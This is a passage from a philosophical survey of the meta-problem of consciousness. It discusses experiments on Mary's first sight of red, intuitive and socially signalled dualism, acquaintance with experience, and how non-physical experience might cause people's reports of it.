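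In the third experiment, Mary saw the rose either clearly or in a flash too brief to notice that still helped her recognise the word "rose". The 29 participants rated the conscious sight as more transformative (d = 1.05) and more likely to appear on a scan (d = 0.78). A fourth experiment repeated this with 56 people and found similar results (d = 1.24 and 1.06). The two ratings for the conscious sight were more closely related (r = 0.63).

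The fifth experiment compared Mary and Jack with two robots that went through matching changes. The 28 participants again found Mary's experience transformative, but not either robot's. Berent expected this because people attribute essences to living things. However, she had removed the words "seeing" and "knowledge" from the robots' stories to avoid making the robots sound human, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

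### What the Mary experiments can establish

Berent can draw a conclusion about Chalmers from these results only by assuming that readers find Mary's experience transformative, and that they do so because it seems non-physical. She acknowledges that both assumptions go beyond what Chalmers claimed, and that her results may count against them rather than against his view.

The assumption about transformation is doubtful because Jackson's argument about Mary depends on her learning a fact that physical science leaves out. Losing a leg transforms a person without teaching them any such fact. Tasting an unfamiliar tea changes a person very little, but if the argument works for red, it works equally well for tea. So ratings of how transformative an experience is do not measure the intuition that Mary learns something new.

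The brain scans raise a bigger problem. A dualist who holds that laws of nature connect every experience to some brain process would confidently predict that Mary's first sight of red will show up on a scan. People can therefore expect experience to leave a trace in the brain without thinking that it is nothing more than brain activity. Berent checked the scan ratings against the replica task and found that people who gave high ratings also tended to expect a replica to share the donor's actions and emotions, but the same dualist would expect that too.

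A reviewer suggested that seeing colour for the first time may simply be a bigger or more emotional change than learning some physics. Berent answers that the third and fourth experiments do not compare seeing with knowing. But they do compare a sight that Mary notices with one that she doesn't, and the reviewer could likewise suggest that the sight she notices is the bigger or more emotional change.

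The fourth experiment also tested whether reactions to Mary depend on dualism. People who found her experience more transformative were more likely to expect a replica to have the donor's actions and emotions (r = 0.32), but a physicalist would expect this too. A dualist would also doubt that the replica will have the donor's knowledge, but the correlation for knowledge was weakly positive (r = 0.18) and not statistically significant. With 56 people, chance could easily account for the difference between the two correlations.

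The samples were small, and all the participants were English speakers recruited online. Even so, the impression that Mary's experience is ghostly and cut off from her body is probably not what makes her case compelling. If it were, participants should not have been so sure that the experience would register in her brain.

Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, argues more broadly that these intuitions cannot be a reliable guide to what consciousness is. People think of consciousness as non-physical when they consider zombies and as physical when they consider Mary, although consciousness itself has not changed. Berent reports experiments on Mary but none on zombies. Berent derives the zombie intuition from intuitive dualism, and admits that a philosophical dualist can explain it equally well. The two judgements are also compatible. Someone who believes that laws of nature tie experience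 to the brain can say that seeing red will show up in Mary's brain, and also that a universe with different laws could contain her brain without the experience.

### From souls to toothaches

Chalmers points out that most research on intuitive dualism is about the self, for instance whether a person could move to another body or survive death, rather than about experience. The two kinds of intuition can occur separately. A person can be sure that death is the end and still find it baffling that a signal in a nerve should hurt, or expect an afterlife without ever having wondered why a toothache hurts.

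In the replica and afterlife tasks, knowledge and beliefs seem the least bodily part of a person. But when people are puzzled about how the mind could be physical, pain bothers them far more than knowing that Canberra is in Australia. If intuitive dualism were the main source of the puzzle, we would expect beliefs to puzzle people most.

Berent proposes that perception stands out because it reaches the bodily essence. This may explain why Mary's first sight of red seems to matter so much, but not why people think science cannot account for it, since something that seems bodily ought to seem easier to explain physically.

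*Love is in the soul, math is in the brain* describes a pattern that fits the philosophical puzzle better. People tended to separate a phenomenon from the brain if it had a felt, first-person side, but not if it lacked one, as reading a map does. They also thought science could better explain the phenomena they located in the brain. So there may be more than one kind of everyday dualism, one that separates thought from the body and another that separates feeling from what science studies. The second dualism is much closer to the hard problem, and Bloom's conflict between physics and mind-reading does not obviously produce that dualism.

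Berent can allow for some variation because she regards intuitive dualism as one pressure that other pressures can outweigh. Cognitive Science Society's *How to tell a dualist?* compares this to buying coffee. Two people may both want good, cheap coffee but choose different cafés because one cares more about quality and the other about price. Similarly, people expect the dead to leave their bodies behind but still bring them food. This is plausible, but a theory with competing pressures can fit almost any result unless it specifies in advance which will be strongest. Berent did predict the results for Mary, but her theory would be more convincing if it also predicted when feeling, rather than thought, will seem separate from the brain.

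### Fast and slow judgements

The philosophers Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols start instead from how people decide that something is conscious. They suggest that people use two processes, which Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, calls the low road and the high road. The low road is fast and automatic. It classifies something as an agent from simple cues, such as eyes or the way the thing moves, and this inclines us to attribute many kinds of mental state to it, including pain. The high road is slow, deliberate reasoning.

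Intuition and reasoning normally agree. A woman who sees her son fall off his bicycle feels at once that he is in pain, and if she thinks about it she reaches the same conclusion. If she instead reads a neuroscientist's account of what is happening in his brain, she may work out that this activity is his pain. But a description of neurons lacks the cues, such as eyes or a fall, that would start the fast, intuitive process. In Peng's summary, the explanatory gap appears because intuition does not confirm what reasoning has established.

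This account predicts that the gap depends on how a system is described. If a description makes a creature sound like a mechanism, people should be less inclined to think it conscious, even if its behaviour is the same. Some evidence supports this, since people's willingness to call an agent conscious changes with whether they think its behaviour is fully determined.

Sytsma's doubts about the model come from experiments with robots. He and Edouard Machery found that ordinary people are much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. If classifying the robot as an agent makes people inclined to attribute all sorts of mental states to it, they should readily attribute both. Fiala and his colleagues can reply that people do feel some inclination to attribute pain to the robot, but overrule it on reflection. They have reported results in response, and neither side has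 clearly won.

Another difficulty, closer to the hard problem, is that the fast process detects minds in others. The woman with the toothache is already certain that she is in pain, without relying on cues such as eyes, and wonders how what she feels could be the neural firing that her dentist describes. The model could still explain why the firing doesn't seem to her like the kind of thing that hurts, which is half of her puzzle. But the process makes people attribute beliefs as well as pains, so if the model is right, an account of the neurons behind a belief should seem to leave out just as much.

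### What the intuitions might be good for

Some accounts explain why people might benefit from the intuitions, whatever produces them. The simplest appeals to fear of death. Mazor credits the anthropologist Ernest Becker with the idea that belief in an immaterial soul arose to help people cope with knowing that they will die. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates comforts his friends before his execution by telling them they will bury only his body. On this account, dualism should be strongest in people who fear death most, and should grow stronger when something reminds them of death.

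This may well help to explain belief in souls, but it does little to explain intuitions about Mary or zombies. The thought that your red might be my green is not comforting. Experience could also be non-physical but depend on a working brain, in which case it would still end at death.

As Chalmers describes it, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 2006 that the sense that we are conscious and more than our bodies convinces us that we have something special to preserve in ourselves and our children. On this view, experience seems magical because people who find it magical think life is more worth living, and try harder to survive and reproduce. In 2011 Humphrey added that self-sustaining feedback loops in the brain create an illusion of "extraordinary otherworldly properties".

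Humphrey's account covers pain and colour as well as souls, because its subject is how experience itself seems. It is also one of the few accounts to explain why people think experience gives life its value, an intuition that Chalmers treats as peripheral. It predicts that people who find their experience more magical will be more attached to life. One might object that mice cling to life without any view about whether their experience is physical. Humphrey could answer that only a creature able to ask whether life is worth living needs this sort of encouragement. The proposed mechanism, feedback, is less convincing as it stands, because feedback also produces effects that nobody finds otherworldly, such as a microphone's squeal.

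### Dualism as a social signal

Mazor, an experimental psychologist at Oxford, observes that Becker, Bloom and Graziano all assume people express dualist beliefs because the beliefs are useful to have. He suggests instead that people have these beliefs because expressing them is useful.

Mazor's argument begins with morality. People care about others largely to the extent that they think them capable of experience, and caring is easier when experience seems to be more than a physical process. Descartes thought that animals were mere mechanisms, and wrote that this view cleared people of any suspicion of crime for eating animals. Mazor similarly links fairness to the idea that one could have been born as someone else, and moral responsibility to free will.

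If dualism makes people kinder, it benefits the group, but that alone would not make it persist, because a physicalist born into a tribe of dualists could take advantage of everyone else's kindness and have more children. Mazor proposes that people may have evolved to prefer friends and partners who *talk* like dualists, since they expect such people to care about others, and this preference would give everyone a reason to talk that way.

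People also believe in private that their experience is irreducible, which Mazor and Lucius Caviola attribute to strategic self-deception. The easiest way to convince others that one believes something is to believe it. Mazor compares the part of the mind that explains our actions to a press secretary, who does the job better without knowing what the president is actually doing. Laughter may work similarly. People think they laugh because something is funny, but they often laugh at their boss's bad jokes, and their laughter would be less convincing if they knew why.

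The account makes three predictions that the others do not. People should judge someone who says that pain is just neurons firing to be colder and less trustworthy. They should sound more dualist when their reputation is at stake. And their views about which creatures are conscious should follow from which ones they want to protect, rather than the other way round. Mazor and Caviola are testing some of the account's hypotheses. Existing studies have found that dualists say they are more helpful, but people who want to appear kind might exaggerate both.

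It isn't clear why the signal has to be dualism. To show that she cares about someone's toothache, a friend has to convince him that she believes it hurts, and she can do that while thinking that the pain is a brain process. Mazor would reply that people tend to hear a physical explanation as a dismissal, as when someone says that a chatbot's sadness is only matrix multiplication. People do seem to react this way, but the reply depends on their already seeing physical processes as too lowly to matter, which is close to what the account was supposed to explain.

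The account also has difficulty with colour. It works well for pain, which matters morally, but insisting that the redness of a tomato is irreducible does not make a person seem kind. If Mazor is right, people should find suffering much harder to reduce than colour, but philosophers have found Mary's first sight of red about as puzzling as any pain.

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, give a social explanation that applies equally well to colour. Because people strongly want others to understand them, they invented mime, language and art to make their inner states public. But only a small part of perception is available for reasoning and report, so no description can reproduce its full richness. This would explain why experience seems impossible to put into words, and it predicts that people will be most puzzled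 by the experiences they find hardest to describe, such as smells rather than shapes. It does less to explain why experience seems non-physical, since nobody could fully describe the movement of water in a river either, yet the river still seems entirely physical.

### The history of the science

Lau and Michel, in *A socio-historical take on the meta-problem of consciousness*, focus on scientists instead. They argue that people can judge experience hard to explain only if they have some idea of what an explanation would be and a candidate that fails to provide one. The usual candidates are poor. It is hard to explain pain by "C-fibres firing", just as it would be hard to explain electricity by Thales's theory that everything is made of water.

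Lau and Michel offer a social explanation, a vicious circle in consciousness research. For much of the twentieth century, studying consciousness could ruin a career, so the subject attracted scientists who were too eminent to be harmed. The neuroscientist John Eccles, a Nobel laureate known for careful work on synapses, went on to propose that the mind acts on the brain through something like the probability fields of quantum mechanics. Admirers from other fields, such as the philosopher Karl Popper in Eccles's case, supported such ideas and gained standing themselves. Critical review suffered, funders stayed away, and the subject kept its bad reputation. People also expected a single revolutionary theory, although in biology the mystery of life faded as researchers solved smaller problems such as heredity.

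Lau and Michel therefore expect the intuition to weaken as the science improves, much as Rosenthal and Weisberg do. Mazor makes the opposite prediction, that people will redefine consciousness as whatever remains unexplained, because they need it to be mysterious. He gives the example that after researchers traced nausea to particular cells in the brainstem, people still asked why the activity of those cells should feel so unpleasant.

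Chalmers doubts that cultural explanations go deep enough, and the history of the intuition supports him here. About six centuries before Descartes, the Persian philosopher Ibn Sina argued that a man floating in darkness, with no sensation of his body, would still be aware of himself. In 1655, Hobbes was already attacking the intuition that thinking needs no body. The sociology of twentieth-century neuroscience cannot have caused intuitions this old. Lau and Michel do not claim that their account fully solves the meta-problem, and it is more plausible as an explanation of why scientists have done so little to weaken an intuition that people already had.

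## The view that we know experience directly

Many philosophers think that people know their own experience directly, much as Ibn Sina thought his floating man would be aware of himself. This allows a simple answer to the meta-problem: people judge experience to be special because it is special, and they know this from having it. Chalmers set this answer aside because it is not neutral between the two sides, but it could still be true.

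### Acquaintance

Acquaintance is a direct relation to one's own experience. Its defenders say it gives knowledge without inference. Bertrand Russell made the term standard. In 1912 he wrote that we are acquainted with whatever we are directly aware of, "without the intermediary of any process of inference or any knowledge of truths". Raleigh, in *The Recent Renaissance Of Acquaintance*, traces the idea further back and notes that some languages have a separate verb for this kind of knowing. French speakers use *connaître* for knowing a person or a taste and *savoir* for knowing that something is so.

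Suppose a woman looks at a patch of red paint on a wall. If she infers from the smell that the paint is fresh, she could be wrong about what the smell indicates. If she judges by eye that the patch is two metres high, she makes no conscious inference, but she still relies on how the patch looks, and a patch can look taller or shorter than it is. If she attends to how the red looks to her and thinks "it is like this", there seems to be no further appearance that could mislead her.

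Acquaintance also differs from ordinary thought in that its object must exist. People can think about a fairy godmother even though there isn't one. An illusionist therefore has to deny that people are acquainted with their experience at all, rather than say that they are acquainted with it but misled.

According to Raleigh, most philosophers who use the term "acquaintance" today hold that acquaintance makes a kind of knowledge possible but is not itself knowledge. Someone who hurries past a red wall may have an experience of red without ever forming a belief about it.

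### A belief that contains the experience

Frankish objected that we can't know experience directly because thinking about it requires a representation. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, had already described a kind of representation that contains the experience as a part.

When Mary sees red and thinks "it is like this", she could mean several things by "this". She could mean the quality that ripe tomatoes usually cause in people, but she could already think about that quality in her black-and-white room without knowing what it is like. She could mean "whatever quality I am attending to now", which picks out a quality without specifying what it is. Or she could mean the quality itself, as she now knows it. Chalmers calls this last kind of concept a pure phenomenal concept and labels the one for red "R".

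The thought "the quality I am attending to is R" is informative, and he explains why with an example. Jill promises to show Jack her favourite shape and then holds up a circle. Jack can think "her favourite shape is that one, whatever it is", but he learns more when he thinks "it is a circle".

Chalmers suggests that a concept like R has a "slot". When the woman attends to her experience, its quality fills the slot and so determines what the concept is about. He imagines Inverted Mary, a physical duplicate of Mary who sees green where Mary sees red. When the two leave their rooms, they say the same words but form different beliefs about how tomatoes look, because different qualities fill the slot. On this account, an experience is part of the belief about it, whereas a tomato is separate from the beliefs it causes. In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler (2012) defends a similar view of some introspective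 judgements.

Chalmers admits that he has no decisive argument against the alternatives. In one alternative, the concept gets its content from a faint mental copy of the experience rather than from the experience itself. Two people could then have exactly the same experience of red for the first time, and one of them could end up believing that tomatoes look the way grass does. Chalmers doubts that this is conceivable, but his doubt is also an intuition about experience, so it will not persuade someone who distrusts such intuitions.

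If he is right, the woman's belief cannot be false, because the quality that gives R its meaning is the same one she is applying it to. But this is true only of beliefs that someone forms by attending to a present experience, and only while the experience lasts. Most beliefs about experience, such as "I am in pain", apply a concept the person already had and can be wrong. The blindfolded student with an icicle at his neck made this kind of mistake when he applied his existing concept of pain to a feeling of cold. If he had also thought "it is like this", that thought would have been a true belief about the feeling of cold.

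People can also be wrong about whether they have a belief that is guaranteed to be true. Chalmers describes Nancy, who tries to form a concept of the exact shade of a patch without noticing that its left and right halves differ. Her concept can't pick out a single shade, but she may think it does.

The thought "this is this" can't be false either, but only because it has no content. The woman's belief does have content, since it rules out her having an experience of green. Still, a belief that can't be false may be unjustified. Someone who correctly guesses a theorem of arithmetic believes something that could not have been false, but she doesn't know it. Chalmers therefore holds that the woman's acquaintance with the red justifies her belief.

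He argues that there is such a relation by pointing out that nobody can take their own height into a thought as the woman takes in the red. They can think of it only as "my height, whatever it is", or through a measurement that may be wrong. The same is true of their age and their chemistry. If only the qualities of experience can be taken into a thought in this way, people presumably have some special relation to them.

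### Whether an explanation can leave acquaintance out

Reductionists still have to explain why people seem to be acquainted with their pain but not with their belief that Canberra is in Australia. A defender of acquaintance can simply say that people are acquainted with the pain and not with the belief.

Balog is a physicalist, but in *Disillusioned* she argues that no explanation of the intuitions can succeed without mentioning acquaintance or something equivalent. She compares the intuitions to the behaviour of someone who likes all carnations except bright red ones. If our explanation of why this person turned down a carnation leaves out its colour, it predicts that she will turn down pink ones too. Similarly, if we explain the intuitions only by concepts that apply directly to inner states and hide their mechanisms, we should expect the same intuitions in Balog's imaginary Yogis, who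 recognise brain states that have no feel. Yet the Yogis readily admit that they don't know what these states are.

One can object that if Yogis talk differently from us, something in their brains must make them do so, and a topic-neutral explanation could cite that difference. Balog accepts that the neural processes have a neural explanation, but says that giving one is a different project from explaining the judgements in everyday psychological terms. This distinction makes her claim easier to defend but less of a threat to reductionists, who could accept it and still discover every cause of what people say.

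### Which intuitions acquaintance supports

If people are acquainted with their experience, then experience exists. This would establish the first premise of the argument from pain, that people sometimes feel pain.

Acquaintance also supports the intuition that Mary gains something when she sees red, though philosophers disagree about what she gains. Chalmers holds that she learns a truth, that seeing red has quality R. In *What acquaintance teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye (2019) hold that acquaintance gives her knowledge of a thing, much as someone might know a city, rather than knowledge of a fact. They add that learning what it is like to see red takes more than acquaintance. If Mary gained only knowledge of a thing, the argument against physicalism would fail, because it requires her to learn a fact she did not already know.

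Acquaintance does not imply that experience is non-physical. Chalmers assumes only that we cannot deduce truths about experience from physical truths, and type-B materialists accept this. His account allows that the quality in the slot is a property of the woman's brain, and that she is acquainted with it without knowing that it is physical. *Natural Acquaintance* criticises physicalists for tending to call acquaintance an illusion, and their opponents for using it to argue against physicalism. It proposes a physical model of acquaintance instead.

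### Whether introspection reveals the nature of experience

Dualists could get further with a stronger claim, known as revelation, that introspection shows us the whole nature of an experience. Russell made a claim like this about colour. He said that when he saw a shade he knew it "perfectly and completely", and that no further knowledge of the colour itself was possible even in theory. Applied to experience, the claim supports a short argument:

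1. By attending to her experience of red, the woman can learn its whole nature.
2. She does not learn in this way that it is physical.
3. So being physical is no part of its nature.

Papineau suggests that people may reason like this without noticing. Chalmers reports that Philip Goff and many other opponents of materialism trace their position to revelation, while materialists such as David Lewis have identified revelation as the main intuition they need to reject.

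Many realists reject it too, because direct contact with something does not usually reveal everything about it. A person can hold a pebble without knowing what it is made of. William James, as Raleigh recounts, thought he was acquainted with the colour blue and the flavour of a pear but could say nothing about their inner nature. Russell had dropped his claim by 1921. He then held that the things we are acquainted with in perception are the basic constituents of the physical world, and allowed that they could have qualities nobody notices.

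Some non-reductionists have a further reason to reject revelation. Constitutive panpsychists believe that human experience consists of vast numbers of much simpler experiences, which belong to the basic parts of matter. Roelofs (2020) points out that if introspection showed us the true nature of experience, it should be obvious that our experience is made up this way, and it isn't. If panpsychists reply that experience is not always as it seems, physicalists can say the same about the impression that experience is non-physical.

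A realist can fall back on the weaker claim that introspection shows what an experience is like but may miss its other properties. This is enough to support the intuitions that experience exists and that Mary gains something, but not the argument above, because being physical could be one of the properties introspection misses. A dualist might answer with Kripke's point that anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. But that only settles which states count as pain, not whether having the feeling shows what it consists of.

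### The zombie who says the same thing

The woman's zombie twin looks at the same wall and also says "it is like this". Chalmers considers an argument he adapts from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. If the zombie forms the same beliefs about experience as the woman, in the same way, and its beliefs are false and unjustified, then hers must be unjustified too.

Chalmers replies that the conscious person and the zombie do not have the same beliefs. The zombie has no experience to fill its concept, so the concept is empty and the belief is either false or has no content. The two also form their beliefs differently, since an experience is part of the conscious person's belief but not of the zombie's. Similarly, someone who sees a tomato and someone who hallucinates one may say the same thing, but the person who sees it can still know it is there.

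The reply shows that the woman could know about her experience even if zombies are possible. It will not convince anyone who doubts that she has experience, because the zombie would give the same reply and insist that its own slot was full. Chalmers suggests that acquaintance with the red may let her rule out every possibility in which the red is absent. If so, she does not need an argument that would convince the illusionist. He uses the same account of belief to answer debunking arguments.

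### From acquaintance to speech

When a woman tells a friend that no brain scan could capture what she sees, nerve signals move her lips and tongue. Her direct acquaintance with her experience is not one of the causes of this movement, so it may not explain her report.

Chalmers discusses a related objection, that beliefs about experience can't be knowledge if experience has no effect on them. He grants for the sake of argument that experience has no physical effects, but answers that being part of a belief is an even closer connection than causing it. This is a good answer about knowledge, but it does not explain speech. The zombie says exactly the same words with an empty slot, so if experience has no physical effects, the red in the woman's slot makes no difference to what she says.

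Realists can reply that an introspective model like the robot's could explain why the woman says what she says, while acquaintance explains what she believes and how she knows it. Chalmers is drawn to a realist theory in which people represent themselves as acquainted with qualities and really are. But he admits that if what people say has a separate explanation, it looks like a strange coincidence that what they say is true.

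Alternatively, realists can give experience a causal role, for instance by holding that it carries out the brain processes that lead to speech. Some such addition seems necessary, since a person's acquaintance with her experience explains her report only if the acquaintance, or the experience itself, affects what she says.

### How acquaintance could provide data

Levine, who introduced the term "explanatory gap", thinks acquaintance is the key to both consciousness and the meta-problem. But in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019), he finds it unclear how, on the view he favours, acquaintance with the contents of experience can provide data for a theory of experience.

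In the passages that Closer to Truth quotes, he describes having an experience as being acquainted with a "virtual world of objects and properties". When the woman looks at the wall, she is acquainted with a red patch in this virtual world. A theory of experience has to explain her relation to the patch, which does not seem to be another thing in that world. She is a bit like someone watching a film, who can describe everything on the screen without having learned what watching a film is.

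Levine tentatively suggests that thinking may have a feel of its own, as seeing does. People come to know about their acquaintance with their experience when they consciously think about it, so the feel of such thoughts might help explain how they know. One difficulty is that not everyone reports such a feel.

Chalmers favours a view on which consciousness involves immediate awareness both of qualities in the world and of itself. If so, the woman is acquainted with her experience as well as with the red, and the experience can serve as data. Chalmers also says that one can simply infer a relation of acquaintance, because it would explain why people have concepts of experience unlike any they have of height. But then acquaintance is a hypothesis, and it must be weighed against the reductionist hypothesis that an introspective model represents such a relation where there is none.

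Even if the woman has data of this kind, she cannot easily share them. Raleigh notes that in 1868 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz granted that direct familiarity with phenomena is as certain as knowledge can be, but thought it unsuitable as a basis for science because nobody can put it into words. Chalmers agrees that no word in a public language expresses exactly what the woman means by "this". Realists can answer that scientists can consult their own experiences, and that people can compare how their experiences are related. For example, people can agree that red looks more like orange than like green, although the tomato-picking robot would give the same answer.

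## How irreducible experience could cause talk about itself

Suppose the woman with the toothache says "I am conscious". If the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, then physical causes are enough to move her lips. It is therefore hard to see what a non-physical pain could contribute to her saying this.

Materialists who identify the woman's pain with a brain process can count it among the causes of her sentence. Non-reductionists need another answer, and saying that experience acts at a higher level doesn't help much, because someone could still explain the sentence neuron by neuron without mentioning her pain. Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *The mind-brain relationship and the perspective of meaning*, makes this objection to Searle, whom he reads as treating experience as an irreducible feature of the brain as a whole.

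### Laws that pair experience with the brain

Correlationists hold that a state of the woman's brain makes her say that she is in pain, and that the same state also gives rise to the pain by a further law of nature. They accept that the pain does not cause her to say so. Similarly, a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and rain. Chalmers prefers a version in which the pain accompanies the underlying sensory state whether or not she introspects, so an animal that never introspects could also be in pain.

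Correlationism requires no change to physics, but it implies that nobody has ever gone to the dentist because a tooth hurt. It also makes the truth of the woman's complaint look like luck, since her zombie twin would make the same complaint. Illusionists can use this apparent luck to argue for their view.

A correlationist might reply that complaint and pain go together because the brain state causes both, but this doesn't explain why the complaint describes the pain. Cutter and Crummett illustrate the gap in *Psychophysical Harmony* with two machines that print words and make noises. One always crunches before printing "HIGH" and buzzes softly before printing "LOUD". The other makes a high-pitched noise before "HIGH" and a loud noise before "LOUD". A common cause inside each machine would explain why certain words go with certain noises, but we would still want to know why the second machine's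 words describe its noises.

Some of the match between people's words and their experience is easy to explain, because experience helps give the words their meaning. If tomatoes had always looked to everyone the way grass does, "reddish" would have meant that look, and people would have used the word correctly. But this doesn't explain why people are right when they say that red looks more like orange than like green. If the laws linking brain states to experience had paired every brain state with the same buzzing sensation, people would still have said this, and it would have been false.

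Chalmers suggests that correlationists look for a deeper principle connecting brain states with experience. In the 1990s he explored the idea that any state that carries information might seem simple and qualitative to a system that introspects it. If so, information could also be a basis for experience. Beliefs are also a problem for this proposal, since they carry information.

### Experience that acts on the brain

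Interactionists deny causal closure and hold that non-physical experience changes what the brain does. Descartes thought it did so through the pineal gland. Some recent interactionists appeal to quantum mechanics instead. Physicists describe a particle with a wave function, which can combine several possible outcomes. In many textbook accounts, measuring the particle "collapses" the wave function to one outcome, with a probability given by the Born rule. If experience causes the collapse, a person's brain could be in a combination of states, each leading her to say a different sentence, until her experience collapses the combination to one of them.

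Chalmers doubts that this would give experience a large enough role in causing what people say. If the woman says "I am conscious" in the outcome that the collapse selects, she probably also says it in many of the outcomes that it eliminates. Her brain activity before the collapse would then explain why she says it. Experience would have more influence if it favoured some outcomes over others, but then brain events should depart from the standard probabilities, which physicists could in principle detect.

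Mukhopadhyay tries to give consciousness an effect without breaking the laws of quantum physics. He proposes that reality has two levels. At the underlying level, the quantum state of the universe develops by its own laws, and nothing mental acts on it. The world we experience is one branch of that state, and a mental aspect of the underlying reality helps to select the branch. Newton's laws could then fail in a brain, because they are only statistical approximations. They resemble the equations for the flow of a liquid, which average over the random motion of its molecules. Even if this is right, we would still need to explain why the selection favours branches in which people describe their experience correctly.

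Interactionists also have to explain how a mind affects the right neurons. To say "red" rather than "green", the woman must activate one group of neurons and not another, although the two may be physiologically very similar. The philosopher Bradford Saad calls this the neural discernment problem and has proposed two models of interaction that would solve it. One of them preserves causal closure by allowing an event to have a mental cause as well as a sufficient physical one.

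A causal influence would not by itself make the reports true. Suppose the noises in the second machine affected what it printed. Higher noises might push it towards words near the end of the alphabet, or louder ones towards longer words. As Cutter and Crummett point out, the influence produces true descriptions only if it follows very particular rules. So interactionists can say that the woman complains because she is in pain, but they still have to explain why pain makes people report pain rather than something else.

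### Experience as the inner nature of matter

Panpsychists who follow Russell try to give experience a causal role without denying causal closure. They observe that physicists describe matter by what it does. For example, an electron's charge is a disposition to repel other electrons and attract protons. This does not tell us what the electron is like in itself. Many panpsychists then argue, as Mørch sets out in *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?*, that dispositions need some other kind of property to ground them, that the only properties of that kind we know are those of experience, and that we can therefore suppose that experience grounds the dispositions of matter. Dispositionalists reply that dispositions need no such ground.

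On the panpsychist view, when charged atoms rush into a nerve cell, very simple experiences cause it to fire. The physicist's account is correct and leaves no room for an outside force, but it describes only the structure of what happens. Experience can therefore help cause the woman's sentence, even though her neurologist can explain the sentence without mentioning experience.

However, the woman is talking about her toothache, not about the experiences of charged atoms. Panpsychists already face the combination problem of explaining how tiny experiences could add up to a human one. Chalmers adds that they must explain how the combined experience plays a central part in what people say about it. If the tiny experiences separately cause everything the woman says, the toothache itself still has no effect on her words.

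Mørch's *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* discusses another objection that Howell and others have raised. If a basic law makes electrons repel each other, they will do so whether their inner nature is like seeing red or like seeing green. Something has to have the charge, but how that thing feels does not seem to matter. Experience would then be a cause in the way that a chess piece's wood is, since the piece has to be made of something but the game would go the same way if it were plastic.

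### Denying that a neutral explanation exists

All these views allow a topic-neutral explanation of what people say. A few non-reductionists might deny that one exists and hold that the effects of experience depend on how it feels, in a way that fits no pattern describable in other terms.

This would make experience indispensable to explaining the reports. But Chalmers finds it far from clear how it would work. One difficulty is that what people say about pain is fairly predictable. Dentists know which procedures will make patients complain, and patients from different countries describe throbbing and stabbing pains in much the same way. If experience produces such regular effects, one can describe the regularity and call its cause "X". If its effects are irregular, it does not explain why people's reports are so alike.

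### Realizationism

Realizationism is the view that experience carries out the processes that produce the intuitions, and so helps to cause them. Interactionists and Russellian panpsychists can be realizationists. So can some materialists, such as those who think consciousness is essentially biological but that in humans it carries out computations silicon could also carry out.

In the version that attracts Chalmers, experience itself makes information available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, so the woman's pain makes information about her tooth available in this way. He also suggests that introspective models may represent experience as simple because experience really is simple and causes them to represent it that way.

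Chalmers considers this the most promising option for non-reductionists because it makes people's judgements about experience depend on experience. On a correlationist view, the woman would be right about her pain by coincidence, like a stopped clock read at the correct time. On a realizationist view, her pain is among the causes of her report, so its accuracy is less of a coincidence.

He is less confident that anyone can work out the details. It isn't straightforward to see how experience could play exactly the required role, whether it acts on the brain from outside or underlies matter. He also worries that the structure of the processes may explain the intuitions, with experience only "a fortunate and optional extra". If something other than pain could have carried out the same processes, it is still a matter of luck that the woman's pain does.

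### Whether some experiences are powers by nature

Mørch's "phenomenal powers view" would remove much of this luck. She argues that pain makes people try to avoid it because of how it feels, and that no further law of nature is needed to connect the two. If we assume that pain has some power to affect the person who feels it, she finds it inconceivable that it could make that person seek more of it for its own sake. By contrast, a billiard ball could conceivably pass straight through another one instead of setting it in motion, even if we assume that it has some power to affect things.

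In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch adds that someone who knew how pain feels could predict this effect without having observed it, whereas nobody could predict how a new kind of particle will behave just by thinking about it. The claim allows for other motives, since people clean a wound although it stings, for fear of infection, and masochists seem to pursue particular pains for the pleasure that comes with them.

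One objection is that avoidance is part of what "pain" means. In reply, Mørch suggests pinching oneself and thinking only "something that feels like this". She thinks the connection between the feeling and avoidance becomes clearer the more one concentrates on the feeling. Another objection comes from pain asymbolia, a disorder in which patients report pain that "doesn't hurt" and have no wish to avoid it. A defender can answer that such pain lacks the feeling on which the argument relies, though this answer makes the claim harder to test.

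The intuitions that concern philosophers are less like the pain case, and Mørch borrows from Harold Langsam to explain them. When the woman looks at a red wall and attends to it, the experience leads her to believe that there is something red in front of her. If she turns her attention inward, the experience leads her to believe that it itself exists and has a certain quality. Her ordinary beliefs about physical things describe nothing like that quality, and the contrast produces the intuition that experience is not physical.

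This would give the intuitions a source in experience itself. But Mørch admits that an experience of red failing to produce the belief is less clearly inconceivable than pain making people seek pain. She attributes this partly to the difficulty of saying what inward attention is, and partly to disagreement about whether beliefs feel like anything. A reductionist can also point out that the robot with an introspective model would form a belief with the same structure.

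To rule out luck completely, Mørch needs experience to be the only thing that could produce the intuitions. She sees no way to guarantee this except by adopting a form of panpsychism in which all causal powers belong to experiences. Her view also gives panpsychists an answer to Howell's objection. If experiences have their powers because of how they feel, an electron's inner nature makes a difference to what the electron does. Replacing something painlike with something pleasurelike would turn repulsion into attraction.

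Mørch's argument also concerns only what pain makes a person try to do, but speech requires the lips to move. Cutter and Crummett find it perfectly conceivable that a pain could directly put out a candle on the other side of the world, or push particles in the brain in ways that don't help anyone avoid the pain. Mørch can connect trying to movement by adding a basic principle that trying to do something tends to bring it about, or by relying on panpsychism. Her explanation of why people call pain irreducible is therefore much more speculative than her explanation of why they want it to stop, where her view is most persuasive.

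### Why pain goes with avoidance

If experience is something over and above the workings of the brain, we need to explain why people avoid what hurts, obvious as that seems. Experiences and brain processes could have been matched differently. We can imagine people who feel bliss when they touch a hot stove but still snatch their hands away, and who feel agony when they eat cake but still ask for more.

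Natural selection does not explain why we aren't like this. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* points out that such creatures would pass on their genes just as well as we do. In a universe where pleasure led to avoidance, animals would have evolved to feel pleasure when injured. Evolution can explain why injury produces whichever feeling leads to avoidance, but not why that feeling is pain.

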